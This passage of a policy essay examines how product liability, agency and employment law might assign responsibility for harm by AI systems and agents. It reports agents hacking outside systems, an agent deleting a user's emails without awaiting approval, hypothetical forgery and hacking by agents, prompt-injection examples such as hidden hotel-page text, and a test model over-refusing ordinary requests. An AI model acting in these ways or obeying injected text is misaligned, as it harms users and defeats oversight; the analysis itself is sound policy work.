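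Section 301 lets the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue in federal court. It doesn't mention companies, even though the headings of sections 101 and 102 refer to harm to a "business or consumer". In Hawley's example of an AI agent crashing a hospital's emergency room, the patients could sue, but the company that owned the hospital apparently could not.

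Section 303 gives people four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and pauses that period for children. Title IV requires foreign developers to name a representative in the United States who can receive legal papers. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law if the lawsuit began afterwards.

Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, joined as cosponsors in March 2026. The U.S. Senate had held no roll-call vote on the bill by the end of August, and it will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that the bill would make companies spend time and money on safety instead of on keeping America's lead in AI. The same objection applies to safety rules for toy cars, and the article doesn't weigh the harm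 to people injured by unsafe systems.

### The European directive

The European Union has already defined software as a product in its liability law, whether the software runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

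A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer expectation test, and the injured person doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system might need an expert to show that the system probably failed, but would not have to explain which part of its training went wrong. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

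Companies remain responsible for software updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. But they have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. A developer might try this defence when a model behaves in a way no researcher had seen before.

The directive covers a narrower range of harm than the AI LEAD Act. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to non-business property, and loss of non-business data. It does not cover the loss of a job because of a false accusation.

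In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims under national negligence rules. Those claims can cover harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The United Kingdom's law is still based on the 1985 directive and defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts.

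### The GUARD Act

Lawsuits and presumptions help families only after a child has been harmed. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, would instead ban companies from providing minors with "AI companions", chatbots that simulate personal relationships or emotional interaction. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

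Senator Josh Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would also require age verification, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which still listed it as "Introduced" in August. In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes a milder measure requiring chatbots to tell minors that they are AI.

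The ban on companions works like the American ban on lawn darts, which regulators imposed in 1988 after the heavy metal darts killed children. A parent suing over a lawn dart had to prove a defect, but the ban made selling one illegal even if it had no defect.

A companion chatbot may be harder to recognise than a lawn dart. If the ban covers any chatbot that responds warmly to a lonely teenager, it could reach most general-purpose chatbots. If it covers only apps that companies sell as companions, it would miss cases like that of Adam Raine, who started by using ChatGPT for homework. Age checks would also require adults to prove their age to use a chatbot.

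### Testing before release

If AI were regulated like drugs, a comparison Gary Marcus made in 2023, a regulator would decide whether a product could be sold before it reached the market. An American drug company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory, then usually in three phases of human trials. The FDA reviews the results, decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular disease, and watches for side effects after approval.

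The comparison with drugs is weakest on the words "particular disease", because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, whereas a trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure. Regulators could still test for specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. That seems workable for the gravest risks, but it would do much less to prevent a chatbot from giving bad advice to an unhappy teenager, which might happen only after months of conversation.

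Approval can also limit a manufacturer's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter barred many state-law claims against its manufacturer. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not bar a claim for inadequate warnings. If Congress wants AI developers to face both tests and lawsuits, it should say so clearly, as the AI LEAD Act does by making compliance with safety rules relevant evidence but not a complete defence.

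Several proposals in Congress borrow parts of the drug model. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and would fine them $1 million a day for releasing one without complying. Reason quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Drug approval also gives the federal government a veto, so the disagreement is over whether AI is dangerous enough to need one.

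Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act focuses on testing. It would set up a mandatory secure environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It would also create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, modelled on aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially, which helps others learn from near misses. Companies are less likely to voluntarily report an incident that could cost them billions of dollars in lawsuits.

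In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a combination of liability and approval. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, with a role for federal courts.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the rules for toys and lifts than to drug approval. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider has to manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and attach the CE mark found on European consumer goods. The provider usually assesses its own system, and independent bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need independent checks, like many medical devices. Those who deploy the system have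 to follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but don't need a regulator's approval before release. The Act also supports the liability directive, under which a court presumes that a system was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

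### Behaviour that nobody specified

It is harder to identify the "design" of an AI model than that of a ladder, where an engineer can find the weak rung in the drawing, because developers train models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. If a chatbot's intended design is to tell the truth, every false answer departs from that design, so it is a manufacturing defect and the developer is strictly liable. If the design is simply the model that training produced, no answer departs from it, so none is a manufacturing defect.

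The AI LEAD Act partly solves this by including "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the design. A developer can't avoid liability just by arguing that it never intended its purchasing agent to forge a manager's approval. But to win a claim of careless design, the patient who missed a treatment still has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design existed. The patient may be unable to show the alternative if nobody knows which change in training would have prevented the forgery.

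The patient doesn't necessarily need to know. The alternative design could be an agent that has no access to the approval system, or a separate program that checks each signature. Engineers have long put guards on blades instead of removing them. This reply works well for agents with a few dangerous powers, but less well for a chatbot, which can only write.

### Systems that change after sale

Under traditional product law, liability depends on whether the product was defective when it left the manufacturer. That makes sense for a toaster, which the manufacturer can't alter after the sale, but an AI company can change its model overnight for every user. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a family alleges that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

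An American court could treat each new version as a new product, which would handle an upgrade like this one. The European rule is better because the company stays liable while it controls the product, and the rule also covers a failure to fix a known danger. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, which matters for an assistant that remembers its user's habits and gradually changes its behaviour without a new version.

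Responsibility is harder to assign for models with published parameters, which anyone can download and alter. The developer can't recall them, and under the AI LEAD Act it is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. If an anonymous user removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, a victim may have no one to sue unless the developer should have made the safeguards harder to remove.

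### Services and speech

According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's filings in the California cases call ChatGPT a "software based service", which would decide whether it is a product if a court agreed. OpenAI has also argued in three Florida lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

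The objection that AI is a service is the weaker of the two. A company supplies the same chatbot to millions of strangers, who can't inspect it, and charging a monthly fee doesn't make it more like a service performed for one customer. Even if a company convinces a court that its chatbot is a service, it can still be sued for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

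The speech objection is more serious. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. But it accepted that navigation charts for pilots can be products because they are technical tools, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

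An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs resembles the chart, while a chatbot that discusses mushrooms, poetry and loneliness is partly like the book. Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it works for missing age checks, but a chatbot's words also result from design, because its developer chose the training data and rewarded some kinds of answers over others. A court that excludes everything the chatbot writes may therefore exclude the main defect.

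The AI LEAD Act asserts that its rules apply "without implicating expressive speech", but that finding would not bind a court on a constitutional question. The EU directive's preamble similarly excludes information from the definition of a product. It is probably best to focus on developer conduct that affects many conversations, such as training a chatbot to prolong them, rather than on whether one sentence was harmful.

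### Models that nobody has sold

Product liability normally begins with a sale. Yet some of the AI agents that hacked outside systems in 2026 were still in testing, so calling agents products, as Hawley does, may not help their victims. The AI LEAD Act requires proof of a defect or a safer alternative "at the time of sale or distribution", but an agent in testing may never have been sold or distributed. The EU directive covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, but testing an agent may not count as putting it into service. The EU's AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before release.

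Victims could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require a sale. For preventing harm, comparing AI to drugs is more useful than comparing it to toasters. An American company can't give an experimental drug to people without first submitting its plan to the FDA, which can stop the trial. A similar rule for AI would apply before a developer connected an untested agent to the internet, not just before selling it.

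Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, have proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as the journalist Edward Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A law about hacking can apply to an agent even if no one has sold it.

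## Who is responsible if AI is an agent acting for someone?

When an office assistant orders a printer for a company, the company has to pay for it, even if the assistant chose the model and nobody else saw the order. In legal terms, the assistant is the agent and the company is the principal. Agency law determines when an agent can bind the principal to a contract and what the agent owes the principal.

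Applied to AI, agency law would make users responsible for the deals their software makes within its authority. It would also require someone, presumably the company behind the software, to be loyal to the user. Unlike product liability, agency law covers ordinary financial loss, such as an expensive purchase the user never wanted, and doesn't require proof of a defect.

### Three meanings of "agent"

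In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office defines an "AI agent" as engineers do, as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts towards a goal, either autonomously or "according to preestablished rules". A thermostat arguably meets that definition, although it doesn't represent anybody.

In agency law, an agent has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Companies count as persons for this purpose, but computer programs do not. A comment in the Restatement calls programs instrumentalities of the people who use them.

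The term "electronic agent" comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The term covers a program, such as an online bookshop's checkout page, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*).

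The drafters' comments to UETA describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the category fits the tool framing despite its name. The difference can matter in court. A principal can sometimes escape a contract if a human agent exceeded their authority in making it, but that argument doesn't apply to a tool, which has no authority to exceed.

### Authority, loyalty and care

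An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. It has apparent authority to make a deal when the principal's words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to make it.

Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager but privately forbids her to spend more than $5,000 on any order. She signs an order for $8,000. She had no actual authority to do so, but the supplier can probably enforce the contract because it saw only her job title. The company can then claim its loss from her. If the supplier had known about the limit, it could not have enforced the contract unless the company later accepted it.

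Agents also owe the principal a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Lawyers call someone with a duty of loyalty a fiduciary. A buyer's estate agent who takes a secret fee from the seller breaches that duty even if the house is a good one. An honest estate agent who forgets to check the flood records breaches the duty of care. A principal may be vicariously liable for injuries an agent causes, mainly when the agent is an employee.

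### Booking "a good hotel"

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Suppose the user, Ana, usually pays about $300 a night, and the agent charges her card $1,900 for one non-refundable night in a suite.

If a human assistant had made the booking, the assistant's actual authority would depend on what "good" meant in context. An assistant who knew that Ana always stayed in $300 rooms could not reasonably have believed that she wanted the suite. The belief might be reasonable if she often stayed in luxury hotels, or if a convention had filled every cheaper room in the city. If it was reasonable, Ana would owe the full price and have no complaint against the assistant.

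If the assistant had no actual authority, Ana would probably still owe the hotel because the assistant had apparent authority. She gave the assistant her card and her account, and hotels sell suites to strangers every day. She could then recover the $1,600 from the assistant.

A court could judge an AI agent's actions by asking what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the same instruction and booking history. That would give a sensible answer in most cases. Recovering the money is harder because the agent has no money of its own. Ana would have to claim against the agent's provider, whose terms of service may make her responsible for its purchases.

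UETA gives the hotel a simpler argument. Under section 14, which the Minnesota Legislature enacted as *Automated Transactions* (2000), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Ana therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the booking. The hotel is in the one state without UETA, but the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that applies if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

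UETA lets people cancel some mistaken transactions, and companies can't remove that right by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this to mean that users can avoid an agent's purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The text of section 10 is narrower, covering an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If Ana used the hotel's website herself and typed 11 nights instead of one, and the site gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by acting promptly and not using the room. She has a much weaker case when her own software chooses the wrong room. She could argue that the software is its provider's electronic agent and that her vague instruction was the error, but the hotel would then lose a sale over a conversation it took no part in.

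Her credit card may not protect her either. Federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised.

The result changes with small changes in the facts.

| Facts | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana often books luxury suites | Ana pays | Ana pays |
| Ana never spends over $300, but the hotel doesn't know | Ana pays the hotel and can claim $1,600 from the assistant | Ana probably pays the hotel, and her claim against the provider is uncertain |
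| The booking request shows the hotel a $400 limit | The hotel can't enforce the booking | The hotel probably can't enforce it, because it had reason to know of the mistake |
| Ana sees the price and approves it | Ana pays | Ana pays |

The last row explains why many providers ask users to confirm a purchase. Confirmation largely settles who pays, but it requires users to check the agent's work, which is part of what they wanted to avoid.

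### The AI AGENT Act

U.S. Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The June draft creates a legal category, the "custodial user agent", for software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be limited in scope and revocable by the user.

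Users would have the right to appoint such an agent as their "authorized representative" to shop, post and change account settings, and the platform would have to give it access on the same terms as the user. Only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month would have this duty, so Ana's agent could demand access to a very large booking site but not to a small hotel's own website.

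Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces this part of the bill to telephone law. In the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC made the telephone monopoly let customers attach their own devices to the network. The comparison works for access, but a telephone never had to decide what its owner would like to buy. For that, the bill borrows from agency law. Under the June draft, a custodial user agent must:

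- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or sell it;
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission.

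Senator Mark Warner's office calls these "fiduciary-like legal obligations" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. Nobody could waive them, even by agreeing to terms of service. A clause that let an agent book any room at any price would not change what Ana could reasonably expect when she asked for a good hotel. The office suggests that providers might still earn money from affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't put the user's interests second. A provider could therefore take a commission from a hotel if it did not affect the agent's choice, though Ana would find it difficult to check whether it had.

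Before an agent could use a platform's interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it meets the requirements, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the agent to wait for that evaluation, so it might handle people's accounts for six months before anyone checked it. Independent bodies could also certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied unless there was evidence against it.

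### Who owes the duties?

The draft places the duties on the agent, but the agent is software and can't pay a fine, so in practice they fall on the provider. The provider would have to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the FTC could remove it from the register if one of its agents broke the rules. For enforcement purposes, a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents would count as the provider's own.

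The FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider that secretly steered 10,000 people to a partner's hotels would have committed 10,000 violations. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so the theoretical maximum would be about $531 million, though courts usually impose much less. If the complaint were about a single badly chosen hotel room, the provider could answer that it had reasonable measures in place and that one mistake is not a pattern.

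The draft sometimes treats the software as if it were a person. It would let a custodial user agent file a complaint with the FTC. It also bans actions that benefit "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, although the obvious danger is that the provider will benefit. A court would probably read the ban as covering the provider, but the Senate could easily make that explicit. The definition of a provider also includes people who run an agent only for themselves. Someone using open-source software to do their own shopping would have to register with the FTC and owe a provider's duties to themselves.

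Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses when it acts without authority. If Ana's agent breached its duty of care, she could complain to the FTC, but the bill gives her no right to sue and doesn't cancel the booking. It does set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government, but not to users, from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

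The same law firm raises the problem of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A hotel's web page might contain invisible text telling agents to choose the most expensive suite. Under ordinary agency law, a hotel that had tricked an agent could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. But a booking site that knew nothing about the trick might still expect to be paid, and the bill doesn't settle that dispute.

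### When the vendor is the agent

A company that makes software can be a legal agent even if the software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression, and he argued that the software discriminated on all three grounds.

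Workday replied that it was not the employer. But federal laws against employment discrimination also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim proceed on that basis. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, whose maker takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

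In Lin's reasoning, the agent was Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. She did not hold that the program was anyone's agent. Like the *Garcia* ruling, her decision came before trial and did not settle whether the company was liable. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

*Mobley* uses agency for a different purpose than Warner's bill does. The bill would protect the principal, such as Ana, from a disloyal agent. In *Mobley*, the principals are the employers, and the person seeking protection is an applicant whom the agent doesn't represent. A loyal hiring agent could carry out an employer's illegal preference for young workers, so duties to the user can't replace duties to other people.

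### A duty of loyalty for companies

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, propose putting fiduciary duties directly on the developers and deployers of consumer agents. They reject putting the duties on software, because it has no legal personhood and no assets. Their proposal has four parts:

1. Companies would disclose commissions and other business relationships that could influence an agent's choices.
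2. They would not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. They would use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
4. They would get the user's consent before an agent took certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duties would apply only while an agent was acting for a user, and only to the task it was given. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, under which the people who run pension plans are fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. A company could owe Ana loyalty when its agent booked her hotel and still try to sell her a more expensive subscription. Their proposal would start with healthcare and finance, where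 professionals already have fiduciary duties.

Their case for going beyond disclosure is convincing. Ana could read a notice that the provider earns commissions and still not know which cheaper hotels the agent passed over. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since users can't see the steering and each loses only a little. That supports giving a regulator the main role, as Warner's bill does.

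Genasci Smith and colleagues argue less convincingly that the common law is unlikely to impose these duties because a principal has to exercise direct control over an agent. The Restatement requires only a right of control, which a principal can have without using it. Clients, for example, rarely supervise each step of their lawyers' work. A user who can give an AI agent instructions and stop it at any time arguably has enough control.

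Consent is a larger obstacle, because providers have not agreed to be anyone's agent. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the providers accepted a duty of loyalty, and all made users bear much of the risk of relying on the product. Courts look at the facts of a relationship as well as its label, so such terms may not always protect a provider, but they make Ana's claim against one harder to win.

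Greenwood proposes that providers promise specific, observable behaviour in a contract, such as disclosing every commission. Some software companies already accept a limited agency role because law firms need it to help keep their clients' communications confidential in court. Individual consumers have much less bargaining power than law firms, which is a good reason for Congress to make the duties compulsory.

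### Testing an agent's loyalty

A duty of loyalty is easier to enforce if someone can test for it. Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses, and ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's instructions were to act as a fiduciary, buy only from approved sellers and spend no more than $200 at a time. Simple software checks and a second AI model then graded its answers.

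The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. When a user asked for AirPods at $179 from Amazon, it checked the limit and the seller and asked for confirmation. When another user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it refused, saying it could only carry out purchases. It also refused to recommend a restaurant. These refusals made the model less useful, but they weren't disloyal to the user. Greenwood attributes all seven failures to this kind of excessive caution.

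The test provides little evidence about secret commissions, the main worry behind a duty of loyalty. Only three scenarios contained anything for the conflict-of-interest checker to assess, and the model passed all three. The perfect score for offering users a chance to confirm also means less because it includes scenarios in which there was nothing to buy. One of the seven failures is debatable, since the model declined on privacy grounds to produce a credit report on a man named John Doe, and many human assistants would rightly have hesitated too.

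Greenwood acknowledges that the model was a stand-in for a real shopping agent, that the scenarios were hand-picked, and that the test did not cover prompt injection or long conversations. The test also graded only what the model wrote, since the model couldn't buy anything. The results show that a regulator could turn some fiduciary duties into repeatable checks, but not that the agents people use in late 2026 are loyal.

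Even a good test has to define what the user wanted. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price, quality, status and ethics, often inconsistently, and that an honest wrong guess may look much like favouritism. If Ana's agent chose the suite because she had once praised a luxury hotel, its records might look the same as those of an agent whose provider earned a commission. Goodman adds that AI systems can't yet reliably explain why they acted, so the records required by Warner's bill may show what an agent did but not why.

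### Can software be an agent at all?

Agency law assumes an agent who can consent to the job, whom the principal can sue, and who wants to avoid dismissal or prison. Software can't consent or be sued, and nobody should rely on it to fear punishment as an employee does.

The software's lack of consent matters least in dealings with third parties. A hotel needs to know that Ana authorised the booking, whether or not her software agreed to work for her. UETA has validated automated contracts for 25 years without requiring the program's consent.

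A more serious problem is that the agent can't be sued. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that she had told her agent, OpenClaw, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. She could have claimed against a human assistant for any loss, but when the agent is software, the claim has to be against a company or the people who wrote the program. If the software is free and open-source, there may be nobody who promised her anything.

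Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could still apply agency law's rules on authority to software. Users would then not be bound by every error the software made, whereas they might be if the law treated it only as a tool. That seems fairer to Ana if the hotel could see that something was wrong, but if it couldn't, apparent authority would usually still bind her.

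Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They argue that the law should judge a program's behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. A court would then not have to ask what the software believed. It would rely mostly on negligence law rather than agency law, and would still have to decide how careful the provider had to be.

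Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to identify problems. An agent often knows more than its principal, has discretion over how to do the job, and may serve someone else's interests. Principals traditionally respond by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, very quickly and on a very large scale. A bonus doesn't motivate a program, and Ana can't watch it compare 400 hotels in a few seconds. According to Goodman, Kolt concludes that agents' loyalty would require specific mechanisms in both their design and the rules that govern them.

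Kolt's doubts apply less to the companies that provide AI agents. A provider responds to fines and lost customers, and with one update it can change how thousands of copies of its agent behave. Punishing the provider could therefore work better than punishing a single human agent, if the provider knows how to correct the behaviour. Engineers often don't know how to do that reliably, so users also need limits that hold when the agent's judgement fails.

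One such limit is a digital credential that states whom an agent represents, which company runs it and what it may do. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, agents now often log in with the user's own details, so a seller can't tell the agent from the user or see what the agent is authorized to do. Warner's draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for such credentials, but wouldn't require providers to adopt them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make adoption a condition of registering with the FTC. If Ana's agent carried a credential with a $400 limit, the hotel's system could reject the suite before charging her card. But Ana would have to think of setting the limit, and it wouldn't stop the agent from booking a bad hotel for $390.

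## Who is responsible if AI is an employee, a professional or a driver?

Employers are liable for the injuries their employees cause on the job, as well as for the agreements employees make as their agents. Treating AI as an employee would put the deployer in the employer's position. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI agent would not have to show that the hospital had been careless, whereas they would if the law treated the agent as a tool.

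Lawmakers have shown little interest in making AI an employee. But several legislatures have made an AI system, or the company behind it, the legal driver of a car, and a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber of medicines.

### When an employer pays

Lawyers call this kind of vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer pays even if it did nothing wrong.

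But the driver's wrong must fall within the scope of her employment. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees are within that scope when they do assigned work or something else under the employer's control, and outside it when they act independently with no intention of serving the employer. An English judge in 1834 described such a servant as "going on a frolic of his own", as the driver would be if she borrowed the firm's van on a Sunday to go to the beach. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, cites a 1995 California case in which the court refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault because the assault was outside the scope of his job.

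Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes two forms. In negligent hiring, the employer picks someone who is likely to cause harm and gives them the chance to do so, as when a firm hires a driver with three drunk-driving convictions. In negligent supervision, the employer fails to train or watch the person properly.

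Both forms apply easily to AI because the fault is the company's. A hospital would be negligent if it gave an agent control of its drug orders after reading that the agent often invented stock figures. But a court could reach that result without calling the agent an employee. That label changes the outcome only when the hospital was careful and the agent did harm anyway.

### The case for employer liability

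The legal scholar Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that whoever controls an AI system should pay for the harm it does, whether or not they are at fault. She points out that AI is what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning it isn't worth suing because it can't pay. Many human employees can't pay much either, so the law long ago let victims sue the employer. The employer can also buy insurance and can choose, train and monitor its workers, while a passer-by can do very little to protect herself.

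Lior's other main argument is that liability rules affect how much a company uses AI. Suppose a hospital's AI agent places 10,000 orders a day, and even with proper care each order carries an expected harm of $0.50. For 2,000 of those orders, using the agent saves the hospital only $0.20 each. In negligence cases, courts rarely consider whether a careful company should have done less of something, so a hospital liable only for negligence will automate all 10,000 orders and leave others to bear the remaining harm. If the hospital must pay for all the harm, it will stop automating the 2,000, which avoids a net loss of $0.30 on each, or $600 a day.

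It can be hard to identify the employer. In 2016 a 300-pound security robot ran over a toddler at a California shopping centre. Lior would probably hold the shopping centre responsible, assuming it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the designer already knew about the malfunction and had not updated the software, it and the shopping centre would share liability.

In a later article, *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (2024), Lior predicts that control will usually lie with developers at first and move towards owners and operators as AI agents become common. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports nearly the opposite view from a panel of British legal experts, who expect that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself.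 The panel's view seems the better guide to AI agents, because a hospital can restrict an agent or switch it off, but only the developer can change how it makes decisions.

In *Employed Algorithms*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis (2022) proposes a simpler test, which would treat an algorithm as a corporation's employee if the corporation has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. He worries that companies can now reduce their liability by automating. If a bank's trader rigs a market, prosecutors can attribute the trader's intent to the bank, but if a program does it, there may be no intent to attribute. In 2019, Diamantis proposed that the law treat a corporation that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same state of mind as one whose staff behave the same way.

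Lior's and Diamantis's rules would sometimes lead to different results. Suppose a self-driving van swerves to avoid a child and hits a cyclist, and no human driver could have done better. Lior's rule seems to make the van's operator pay. Diamantis would hold the company liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee", and an employer is not liable when its human driver did nothing wrong. His rule is more faithful to the comparison with an employee, which Lior uses to argue for what is really strict liability for AI.

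### Can software go on a frolic?

Lior claims that an AI system can't act outside the scope of its employment, which lawyers call going on a frolic, because it has a single purpose and is excessively loyal. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that such claims predate recent AI by decades, and cites the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who thought that only the computers in science fiction would go on a frolic. By September 2026, however, AI companies had disclosed that their own models had hacked outside systems, which looks a lot like a frolic.

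*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether the agent acted within the scope its deployer had configured. In its example, an agent that handles complaints receives a poisoned instruction and refunds money to someone not entitled to it. Issuing refunds is part of the agent's job, so the company is responsible. The test comes from *State Bank of India v. Shyama Devi* (1978), in which India's Supreme Court found that a bank employee's fraud fell outside the course of his employment.

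Limiting vicarious liability to what an AI agent was configured to do would be a poor test in the most worrying cases. Suppose a hospital's agent breaks into a supplier's computers to move the hospital's order up the queue. The supplier would have no vicarious claim against the hospital, because hacking is misconduct that nobody configured the agent to commit.

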